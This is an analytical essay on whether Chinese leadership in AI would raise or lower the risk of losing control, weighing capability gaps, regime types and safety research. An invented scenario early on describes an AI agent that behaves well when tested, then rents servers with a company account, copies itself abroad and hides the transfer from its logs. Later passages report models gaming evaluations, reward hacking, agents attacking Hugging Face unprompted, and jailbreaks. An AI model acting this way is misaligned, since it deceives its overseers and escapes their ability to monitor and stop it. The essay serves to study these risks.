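# Would an Authoritarian State Leading in AI Make Loss of Control More or Less Likely?

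## The question, the terms and where China stands in AI

An authoritarian state, or autocracy, is one whose rulers the public cannot remove through free elections. If such a state led the world in advanced artificial intelligence, would people be more or less likely to lose control of the technology than if a democracy led? In practice, the comparison is between China and the United States, which leads today.

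The answer matters to governments now because some people in the American AI industry want to slow development of the most capable systems until safety work catches up. The usual reply is that China would then pull ahead. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by the China researcher Zilan Qian, quotes Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes allows. The strength of that argument depends partly on how Beijing would handle dangerous systems if it had the best ones.

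No autocracy has led in AI, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from what Chinese officials have said and done about AI so far, how authoritarian governments dealt with industrial accidents and epidemics, and how China manages its nuclear weapons. Each case resembles a runaway AI system in some ways and differs in others, and people who agree on the facts still disagree about which similarities matter.

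Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. In the online forum thread *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, the opening post grants that a great power would get an AI that serves its national interest, and asks why the American government's version should be better than the Chinese Communist Party's for a citizen of neither country. Many replies weigh the morals of the two governments. One reply argues that the first question is whether a country's laboratories are likely to produce a system that does what its makers intend. Loss of control belongs to that first question. A person could think Beijing's aims much worse than Washington's and still think China less likely to lose control of its AI, or the reverse.

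### Alignment and loss of control

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its makers intend, and misaligned if it pursues others. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. Misalignment and loss of control often go together, but a misaligned system that its operator can switch off is still under human control.

Suppose a developer uses an AI agent, a system that carries out long computer tasks on its own, to improve its next model. The developer trained the agent by rewarding higher test scores, and the agent learned to keep experiments running and scores rising, which is close to the intended goal. In checks before release, it recognises that it is being tested and follows the rules. Once it starts work, it runs into a limit on computing time, so it uses a company account to rent servers abroad, copies itself onto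 them and leaves the transfer out of its log. Weeks later an engineer notices the bills. By then, shutting down the company's own machines won't stop the agent, because copies are running elsewhere and the company doesn't know how many.

The story is invented, but something like one of its steps already happens in real systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The agent's job also matters. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for a loop in which AI systems do the research behind more capable AI systems, and the faster that loop runs, the less time people have to notice that something has gone wrong.

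Definitions of loss of control differ somewhat. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) find that most authors use the phrase to mean that people can no longer constrain or oversee an AI system. Chin and colleagues prefer a definition based on what people can do, in which people are in control when they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This takes a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. In the story above, sensing fails first, when a log entry is missing, and intervention fails later, when the shutdown reaches only some of the copies.

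Chin and colleagues also stress that control is always relative to someone, which matters a good deal for autocracies. A system that obeyed one ruler to the letter would leave that ruler in control and might leave everyone else with none. This is not loss of control on the usual definition, and it is closer to what Bengio and colleagues call malicious use, whereas they class loss of control as a malfunction. The harm could be just as lasting, and fears of value lock-in, in which a regime fixes its values for good, are about this case.

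### Kinds of autocracy, and why China is the main case

Autocracies differ in who can constrain the leader. In the late 1990s, the political scientist Barbara Geddes classified them by who controls policy and appointments, and most later work builds on her scheme. In a single-party regime, a party organisation shares and limits the leader's power. The Soviet party leadership, for instance, forced Nikita Khrushchev out of office in 1964. In a personalist regime, one leader decides largely free of party, army or colleagues, as Saddam Hussein did in Iraq. In a military regime, a group of officers makes the major decisions, and in a monarchy such as Saudi Arabia, a ruling family does.

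Real states mix these types, and a state can drift from one to another without a change of government. The Communist Party has ruled China since 1949, first under Mao's personal dominance and then, for some decades, under leaders constrained by senior colleagues and retirement norms. In 2018 China's legislature dropped the limit on presidential terms, and in 2022 Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader. Scholars now disagree about how far China still fits the single-party type.

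China is the main case because no other autocracy is close to the frontier of AI. The United Arab Emirates has a state-backed laboratory that publishes its own models, and Russia's large technology companies train theirs, but neither country's models compete with the leading American or Chinese ones. A state leads in AI when its developers have the most capable systems, by a wide enough margin to set the pace for others. By that standard, the United States leads at the end of 2026 and China is the only plausible successor.

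### How far behind China is

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides the Chinese developers into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is also a start-up. All are companies, not government laboratories. Most publish their best models as open weights, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run the models, and no one can recall them afterwards.

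The research organisation Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States. In data up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, and by seven on average.

Epoch AI has compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. Since January 2026, the best open models have lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. This is a rough substitute for a comparison between countries, because the strongest recent open models on the list come from Chinese developers.

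The lag in months depends on how one counts it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. By that comparison, Moonshot was about five months behind. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, in the same week as Kimi K2.6. Another Epoch AI series shows the frontier rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace the gap of nearly 8 points equals six to seven months of progress. The second estimate is longer because Gemini 3 Pro scored almost 2 points higher than Kimi K2.6, a difference of more than a month and a half at that pace.

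The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, looked at one dangerous skill, hacking. For AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, testers ran two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on the same tasks as earlier closed models:

- On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older than itself.
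- On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025. It warns against extending this result to other abilities, and it does not predict whether Chinese developers will match the unusually large jumps that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Early signs suggested that they had not yet done so. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking but stayed well behind the leading American systems.

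Other published figures make the gap look almost closed. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% difference, taken from Stanford University's annual AI Index. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an estimate of 3% by Bloomberg Intelligence in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. That estimate rests on a single leaderboard, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, though only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. These figures conflict with Epoch's less than they seem to, because a percentage difference in test scores reveals little about how long the follower will need to catch up.

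The gap may have widened again since. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* put the best Chinese model at 47 and the best public American one at 65 on another composite index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, and suggested that the lag could reach nine months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December, estimates six to seven months by public release dates. Counting unreleased models would add about two months by its estimate, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese ones tend to rush theirs out. Six to seven months therefore seems the best single figure for the end of 2026, though it is more likely too low than too high.

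A Chinese lead would need more than a continuation of this trend. The top American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, and ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, recovers roughly half of that. But a developer can only distil from a model that is ahead of its own, so this advantage would disappear as China caught up. To take the lead, China would have to overcome the shortage of advanced chips or find a method that makes them matter less, or the United States would have to slow down considerably. According to ChinaTalk, even a deliberate American slowdown would probably not use up the whole lead. A Chinese lead is therefore possible, but it is not the default outcome.

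### Five parts of taking the danger seriously

People often ask whether Beijing or Washington "takes the risk seriously", as if that were one attitude that a government has or lacks. The invented case of the agent on rented servers shows at least five separate things that would have to go right:

- Seeing the danger. The leaders have to believe that a system can slip away by itself, and that this differs from hackers, foreign sabotage or offensive output. Official Chinese documents do mention loss of control, though a mention can be a formality.
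- Hearing of failures. The engineer who notices the bills has to tell a manager, who has to tell someone with authority. Upward reporting is the general name for this passing of information, bad news included, from those who see it to those who decide.
- Being able to stop. Someone needs the legal power to halt the work, the technical means to make the halt effective, and the willingness to bear the cost if a rival carries on.
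- Judging well at the top. With the report on the desk, the leader still has to weigh an uncertain danger against a certain loss of time, and it helps if somebody in the room can say that the leader is wrong.
- Giving the system safe goals. This falls to the developers, but governments affect it through what they require of models. Chinese rules, for example, demand that AI output conform to the state's political line.

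A leader can do well on one of these and badly on another. A ruler might believe warnings about runaway AI but never learn of a near miss in his own laboratories. A government might get prompt and honest reports but lack the power to make a company stop.

The other four parts matter much less if the developers get the system's goals right, but if they don't, recovery requires all four to succeed in turn. A government with a 99% chance each of seeing the danger, judging it correctly and stopping the work, but only a 50% chance of hearing about it in time, would succeed a little under half the time. A government with an 85% chance at each step has a lower average but would succeed slightly more often, at 52%. These figures are made up, and the steps are not really independent, since a leader who fears runaway AI will presumably press harder for reports about it. Still, the arithmetic is a reason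 to look for the weakest step in each political system before giving much credit for the strongest.

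## The view that an authoritarian leader would guard against loss of control more closely

Some people expect an autocracy to do better than a democracy on three of those five parts. Its rulers would see the danger early because they fear any power they don't control. They could stop dangerous work without asking anyone's permission. In China, many leaders trained as engineers, so they might judge a technical warning on its merits. Few writers make all three claims together. Yuval Noah Harari and Scott Veitch, who argue the first most fully, do not conclude that autocracies will be careful.

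### Rulers who cannot frighten a machine

Authoritarian rulers work hard to prevent anyone else from building an independent base of power. The Chinese Communist Party commands the army directly, keeps Party cells inside private companies, and has suppressed religious movements and student groups that posed no military threat. A very capable AI acting on its own would be a new kind of independent power, and the usual tools against rivals would not work on it.

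Harari, a historian, makes this case in his book *Nexus* (2024). According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, bots are immune to fear and punishment, so regimes that rule by fear and punishment struggle to control them. The reviewer in Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* writes, "You can't send an AI to the gulag." Harari also thinks autocracies will have trouble teaching machines their unwritten rules. Russia's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, but Russians know not to rely on it. A chatbot instructed to respect Russian law might take the guarantee literally.

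In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) arrives at the same problem through legal theory. He argues that autonomous AI is moving beyond the reach of law in every kind of state, because law works by threatening sanctions and a program has nothing to lose. Authoritarian states depend on such threats more than most. Police can track a suspect, detain him and force a confession, but an AI agent can move to another country, copy itself or change its form. Rewards also fail, because a regime that relies on loyalty, sacrifice and honour can get only an imitation of them from a machine.

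An autocrat may also have a stronger motive than an elected leader to guard against loss of control. An American president leaves office after eight years at most and can expect a comfortable retirement. A dictator who loses power may lose his freedom or his life, and he expects to still be in charge in ten years, when a system he approved today might go wrong. If people take more care when they have more to lose, the dictator should be more careful.

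Neither Veitch nor Harari concludes that an authoritarian leader would guard against loss of control more closely. Veitch concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, which could be true even if they are careless. He expects them to try to align AI with their values and discover the limits of this afterwards. Harari thinks that an algorithmic takeover could happen "far more easily" in an authoritarian regime than in a democracy, and that it would only require the people at the top to trust the algorithm enough.

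This view depends mainly on whether rulers would trust AI, and fear of rivals could push them either way. An autocrat who sees AI as a rival will restrict it tightly. But the rivals he knows are human, such as generals who might stage a coup, officials who might defect and police who might refuse to fire on a crowd. An AI has no relatives, faction or friends in the army, so he might see it as the first subordinate he doesn't have to watch. In that case the same fear would lead him to hand surveillance, policing and perhaps military command to AI sooner than an elected leader would.

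So far, Chinese security officials' public warnings about AI have mostly concerned how people might use it. Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian news report that draws on Newsweek, describes a September article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. Chen listed six main risks from AI and put the security of the regime first, warning that hostile forces could use models outside Chinese control to spread messages that threaten "political security". His other risks included attacks on critical infrastructure, the theft of sensitive data by foreign intelligence services, and export restrictions. As the report summarises them, none is clearly about an AI that escapes its operators' control, although other official documents do describe that scenario. Chen's job is to look for foreign enemies, so his list probably understates how much the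 rest of the government worries about losing control of AI.

Even a ruler who fears AI wants it to obey him, which is a narrower aim than safety for everyone. That obedience would do much to prevent loss of control, but it leaves at least two gaps. First, the regime may test for the wrong kind of obedience. A model can give approved answers about the Party and still leave a transfer out of its log, as the agent in the invented story did. Second, some failures would mainly hurt other people. A Chinese open-weight model that someone modifies and sets loose on foreign servers does not obviously threaten the leadership in Beijing, at least at first.

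Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, argues that countries should share what they learn about making AI benign, because no country wants AI to get out of control anywhere else. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported this in *川普把AI改名「超級智慧」 辛頓：證明他對AI幾乎一無所知*. His argument is a plausible reply to the worry about foreign victims if the takeover would eventually reach everyone. But it applies to Washington as much as to Beijing, so it gives no reason to expect more care from an autocracy.

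### One authority that can stop the work

Veitch also sets out the case for central restraint before he rejects it. Authoritarian states can effectively monitor and control citizens and companies, with little or no supervision from courts, the press or civil society. Such a government could order an AI laboratory to end a training run, keep a finished model off the market, or merge rival companies so that none of them feels pressed to rush. A democratic government would need a legal basis for each step, and would then have to withstand lawsuits, lobbying and the next election.

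China's action against its technology companies in 2020 and 2021 is the best evidence that this power is real. In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ant Group, the payments and lending company that he controlled, was about to sell at least $34 billion of shares in what would have been the largest listing in history. On 3 November, two days before trading was to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale. In December, regulators opened a monopoly investigation into Alibaba, and the following April they fined it 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion).

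In July 2021, Chinese regulators ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company listed in New York. Later that month, the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in core school subjects, which wiped out most of an industry worth around $100 billion. The government continued its crackdown even as Chinese technology shares lost more than a trillion dollars in value.

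The American system moves much more slowly. The Justice Department sued Google for illegally maintaining a monopoly two weeks before Shanghai suspended the Ant sale. A judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025, nearly five years after the suit began, and he refused the government's request to make Google sell its browser. If an AI system had to be stopped within days, the Chinese approach would have a clear advantage.

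It is less clear that Beijing would use the power early enough. Regulators had watched Ant grow for years. By mid-2020 it had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of outstanding consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, which left the banks with nearly all the risk. Officials had concerns about this well before Ma's speech, but the sudden halt came only after he had challenged them in public. That timing fits the regime-fear argument much better than the idea that Beijing watches carefully for technical danger, because the loans were just as risky before the speech.

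The companies were also easy to find and punish. Even so, some tutors carried on in private homes and charged more. Large AI training runs would be harder to hide than tutors, since they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity in one place. But closing a company does not remove a model that is already on other people's computers.

The biggest difference is that no foreign rival gained when China shut down its tutoring companies, whereas halting AI development could hand the lead to the United States. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that a senior official called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main field of rivalry with the United States. According to Mint, the people who build and regulate China's leading models will not slow down while America improves its own. The technology crackdown also faded once it became expensive.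 In 2022, with the economy weak, the leadership promised to support the same companies again, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

Merging rival AI laboratories could speed up development as easily as it could make it more cautious. In 2015 the Chinese government merged its two big train manufacturers, CNR and CSR, which had been undercutting each other's bids abroad, to make them stronger competitors. Both were state-owned, whereas the leading AI developers are private, though that would probably not stop a determined leadership. A merged Chinese laboratory would have more chips in one place and no domestic competitor. It could use this position to run more safety tests or to train a bigger model, depending on what the leadership wanted.

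Central control is also looser in practice than it looks from outside. Logogram's newsletter post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that Xi does not set all Chinese policy, and that the party-state puts pressure on companies without fully directing them. DeepSeek, for instance, grew out of a hedge fund. This weakens the claim that one authority already decides what happens in Chinese laboratories. It does less to weaken the claim that the authority could step in during an emergency, as it did with Ant.

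Hinton has a more basic objection to relying on any power to stop an AI system. In 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), a translation by the Chinese news site Guancha of an American television interview, he says he doesn't believe in an emergency off switch because a superintelligent system would talk whoever held the switch out of pressing it. He says current systems are already about as good as people at persuasion, and a superintelligent one would be far better. Hinton means this as a problem for every country, but it somewhat weakens the case for central restraint, because a system has fewer people to persuade when fewer people must agree to halt it.

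### Engineers in the leadership

Hinton is also the best-known advocate of the view that Chinese leaders understand the danger better. Digitimes, citing an interview with the Financial Times, reports that he praised their engineering backgrounds and said that many Chinese officials grasp the existential risk more deeply than their Western counterparts. He mentioned being invited to Shanghai and discussing the subject there. Guancha's title for the television interview translates as "China's understanding of AI goes much deeper than the US government's".

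Engineers learn that complicated systems fail in ways nobody designed, and that a part which works in testing can fail under load. A leader trained as an engineer might follow an argument about an AI that games its tests without needing an industry executive to explain it. American politicians depend more on such executives. Hinton complains in the interview that the people who own AI companies have an obvious interest in avoiding regulation and are also, by and large, the people who advise the government.

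The premise that China's leaders have technical training was truer twenty years ago. In 2002 all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body, had trained as engineers. Of the seven who took office in 2022, three had. Xi studied chemical engineering, Li Qiang agricultural machinery and Ding Xuexiang metal forming. The others' subjects included philosophy, economics and literature. Some relevant expertise remains close to the top. The wider Politburo appointed that year included Li Ganjie, who had previously run China's nuclear safety regulator. That job is good preparation for understanding why a dangerous machine needs independent inspectors.

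Leaders who are open to technical arguments can also be persuaded by bad ones. Around 1980, Song Jian, a missile scientist, used computer projections to argue that China's population was heading for disaster. His figures helped to persuade the leadership to adopt the one-child policy, which the state enforced for 35 years, at times with forced abortions and sterilisations. The projections looked rigorous, and the leaders who accepted them were showing the openness to technical arguments that Hinton admires. The author Dan Wang, who calls China an engineering state, sees a pattern in such cases. He discussed his own experience of China's pandemic restrictions at the Hoover Institution, whose summary describes a country with a "relentless thirst to build that comes with a terrible human cost". The engineers who run such a state might accept that an AI system could fail, but they might just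 as readily accept that clever enough controls would let them build it anyway.

Hinton's evidence is weak too. The officials he met had chosen to invite a famous critic of AI to Shanghai, so they are likely to be more worried about AI than their colleagues. They also had a diplomatic reason to agree with him, since a government that wants a say in global AI rules benefits from looking responsible.

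The Party's publications for its own members are better evidence. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) says the article did not call for slowing down. He also has the impression that Chinese AI companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously but not yet systems far beyond it, and the case for drastic caution rests mostly on the latter. So the technical argument has reached at least some people near the top of the Party, but so far it has not led them to any conclusion that would slow China down.

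This might change if China were ahead. Some engineers at the leading Chinese laboratories told Mint that the apocalypse felt like a distant concern while they were still months behind the Americans. Zilan Qian, the China researcher, told Mint that staff at American laboratories may simply see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. A Chinese developer in the lead would see that behaviour first-hand, and it would lose less by pausing because nobody would be ahead of it. China's current refusal to slow down is therefore weaker evidence of how it would act in the lead than it appears. But any leading country would have the same advantages, so they are a reason to expect a leading China to be more careful than today's China, not more careful than a leading America.

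## The view that an authoritarian leader would be more likely to lose control

The opposite view is more common in Washington and in the American AI industry. Some who hold it cite the way China's government covers up accidents. Others cite how few people in China work on keeping very capable AI under control, or the lack of anyone outside the state who could object. Some of these reasons would hold only while China is behind.

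### Disaster amnesia

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the best-known version of this argument in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023). They compare what happens after accidents in the United States and China. When a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio in February 2023, the news spread across the United States, and within months state legislators were working on new safety rules. In China, they argue, the Communist Party restricts coverage and officials falsify death tolls, so the public knows too little about accidents to demand changes, and business owners learn that carelessness has few consequences.

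Drexel and Kelley call the result "disaster amnesia". People forget the worst experiences with new technology, but they can see every day how much richer technology has made them. So they accept technological risk more readily, as do the companies that build the technology and the officials who approve it. As evidence, Drexel and Kelley cite a 2022 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, the highest share in any country, compared with 35% of Americans.

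They also reply to two objections. The first is that China regulates AI more than the United States does. They answer that much of this regulation aims to keep companies obedient and to suppress information that threatens the regime. The second is that China is behind in AI. They answer that Chinese companies are good at adapting other people's models and can strip out the safety features in the process.

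Drexel and Kelley were writing about accidents such as a market crash, a cyberattack that spreads too far or an engineered disease, and they set aside the more extreme fears about superhuman AI. Disaster amnesia affects the risk of losing control only indirectly, by making developers less careful in general. That is plausible, since a company that tolerates unsafe machinery may also ignore a warning sign such as an unexplained bill for rented servers.

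The survey is weaker evidence than it looks because Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI, and a person can like a translation app and still fear losing control of AI. India, a democracy whose newspapers report accidents freely, scored 71%, close behind China, while France and Canada were as pessimistic as the United States. Fast economic growth explains that pattern at least as well as censorship does.

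Chinese opinion has not cooled since. Asterisk, a magazine, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans, a gap about as wide as in 2022. Asterisk suggests that fear can look like optimism in a population that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. A worker afraid of being left behind may rush to adopt AI, and a pollster would probably record that as enthusiasm. American pessimism is also a poor measure of concern about loss of control because, according to Asterisk, Americans worry most about their jobs.

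Drexel and Kelley's other main example is He Jiankui, the scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. He expected praise in China and at first got some, but the government turned on him after an international outcry. Chinese experts did recognize the risk, though. More than a hundred of the country's scientists signed a public letter condemning the experiment almost as soon as the news broke, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The authorities do seem to have acted only after foreign journalists had the story, but that is better evidence that outside scrutiny matters than that China is reckless.

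### Amodei on a Chinese lead

Dario Amodei's claim is more recent and more directly about advanced AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls on developers to slow down so that safety work can keep up, because AI now does much more of the work of building its successors, and because in the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. But he would slow down only as far as the American lead allows, because he thinks a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger".

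*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's claim that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Even if they avoid those risks, he adds, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

The drones are a case of misuse, and much of what Amodei and his company have published about China concerns misuse too:

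- In a January essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me".
- In July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, he described a "nightmare scenario" in which an authoritarian state builds the strongest models and uses them for military superiority or surveillance.
- Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, warns that AI could remove a regime's dependence on human enforcers and so make repression much cheaper.

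All of this could happen with perfectly aligned AI, so it has no bearing on whether China would lose control.

The sentence about alignment does bear on loss of control, but Amodei supports it much less. Bauschard objects that the claim of grave danger is "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei's reasoning is probably that American companies would be pacing themselves by then and Chinese ones would not. If so, an American company that had not agreed to slow down would run the same risks. Amodei's main example of misaligned agents is also American, and he says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents fit badly with the phrase "carefully preventing", although he could reply that American companies have at least begun to respond.

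In a CNN interview reported in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, Amodei was asked whether AI could kill people. He said that going too slowly would put "the wrong people" in charge and make it very likely that things go wrong, but he did not say whether those people would lose control of AI or use it badly. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the policies he bases on this argument.

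The Anthropic paper gives some evidence of how careful Chinese laboratories are. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. An American government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, compared with 8% for American models. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, reports in *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* that its researchers obtained instructions for making weapons and drugs from DeepSeek and Alibaba models with a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier.

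These tests measure whether people can get a model to help them do harm. A model that refuses nothing isn't necessarily more likely to escape its operators' control. Still, a developer that skips this fairly easy safety work probably also skips the harder work of checking whether its agents hide things.

### Less safety work and a narrow lead

A more complete argument about misalignment circulates among effective altruists, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and who often rank AI takeover among the worst threats to humanity. It goes as follows:

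1. Most research on misaligned AI has come from the West, and far fewer people in China have a deep understanding of the danger from systems much smarter than humans.
2. If China led, the leading project would therefore put less effort into preventing a takeover.
3. The United States is ahead now, so a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, and both countries would be racing.
4. A narrow lead leaves little time for safety work. The United States, by contrast, could build up a large lead and spend some of it on safety at the crucial moment.

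A larger lead gives a developer more time for safety work. Suppose making a new system safe takes nine extra months. A developer with a one-year lead can do the work and still finish first, but one with a three-month lead would end up six months behind and would be tempted to skip some or all of the work. Amodei made a similar point in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, saying that if the two countries are level, nothing stops either from continuing. Anthropic adds that governments in a close race may also avoid passing safety rules for fear of falling behind.

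The claim that a Chinese lead would be narrow seems right, at least at first. American laboratories have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so if China moved ahead, it would have good reason to fear losing its lead. The lead could widen if AI systems did most of the research, but Anthropic expects that process to favor whoever has the most computing power. However, this step of the argument would apply equally to a democracy that overtook an autocracy by a few months.

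The final step assumes that the United States would use a large lead to work on safety, and even people who make the argument admit that it might not. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Judging by the policies meant to slow China down, she thinks the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", in which case the United States would never feel far enough ahead to slow down.

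Those who make this argument concede that by the time China led, its government would probably have put the country's AI developers under central control, so they would no longer race one another and might do more safety work. They consider this effect fairly weak and think centralisation causes problems of its own. They may be underrating this benefit. Amodei's plan needs American companies to agree on common limits, and he says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will require government support. Beijing could impose such limits by order, though it might not want to.

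### Fewer people who can object from outside

American AI developers face scrutiny from people they don't control. Journalists investigate them, and lawsuits can force them to hand over internal documents, as Elon Musk's case against OpenAI did. Employees can also leave and explain why. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to NDTV, his post received more than 150 million views, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had to respond to it on national television.

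Independent evaluators are another check. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack. In his September essay, Amodei commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they can report incidents and examine how the company trains its models.

China has much less outside scrutiny of AI laboratories. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) kept a public ledger of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, but later removed it and said it would publish future findings through state databases. China set up a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes in February 2025, but Carnegie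 Endowment (2025) finds that it does not appear equipped to test the most advanced models.

Chinese companies rarely publish their own tests either. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that 31 of them had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The total must include many minor versions, the companies may have run tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. More tellingly, no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model along with public tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.

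The American checks are weaker than they look. Colville notes that neither country has a general law requiring companies to tell the public about serious AI incidents, and that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose theirs. Evaluators also depend on companies for access, and outside scrutiny did not prevent the Hugging Face attack.

Publicity did let other people learn from the attack. Amodei gives the attack as one of his two reasons for calling for a slowdown, although it happened at a rival company. A similar incident at a Chinese laboratory would probably have a different outcome. On the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the technology analyst Kendra Schaefer says that China does take AI risk seriously. But the episode's summary suggests, based on Beijing's handling of COVID-19, that China would close itself off after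 a major incident rather than share what had happened.

Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, so Beijing may hear of a failure that the public never learns about. Outside checks, such as independent journalists, courts and campaign groups, would therefore matter most if the leadership knew about a danger and carried on anyway. This part of the case depends most clearly on regime type, because the Party restricts these checks whether China is ahead or behind in AI.

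### What might change if China took the lead

Other parts of the case may depend on China being behind in AI. Drexel and Kelley argue that ambitious challengers usually take more risks than established powers because they are trying to catch up. By that logic, China would have less reason to take risks if it led, though its disaster amnesia would remain.

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese AI policy has shifted back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how China's leaders rated its technology and economy against other countries'. If confidence makes them stricter, a China that led in AI would regulate it more tightly than it does today. But much of the regulation so far has concerned political content, so stricter rules would not necessarily reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

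The shortage of researchers may also be partly a result of being behind. Amodei thinks slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and researchers could have learned little from them. Chinese researchers have mostly had weaker models to study. Chinese laboratories do work on the central problem. Colville describes a June paper by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models on reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to raise its score. The team concludes that developers can't simply patch the problem away. But the field has had less time to grow in China. OpenAI researchers, including Amodei, gave the best-known example of reward hacking in 2016, an agent in a boat-racing game that scored points by circling instead of finishing the race.

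Chinese research on AI safety has grown since Drexel and Kelley wrote. In early 2024 Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI and identified 11 key research groups in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Recent work comes closer to loss of control. Issue #23 of Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lists a paper that measures the risk of AI agents copying themselves. The newsletter also reports that Concordia launched the second version of a platform that monitors the risks of leading models in July 2026.

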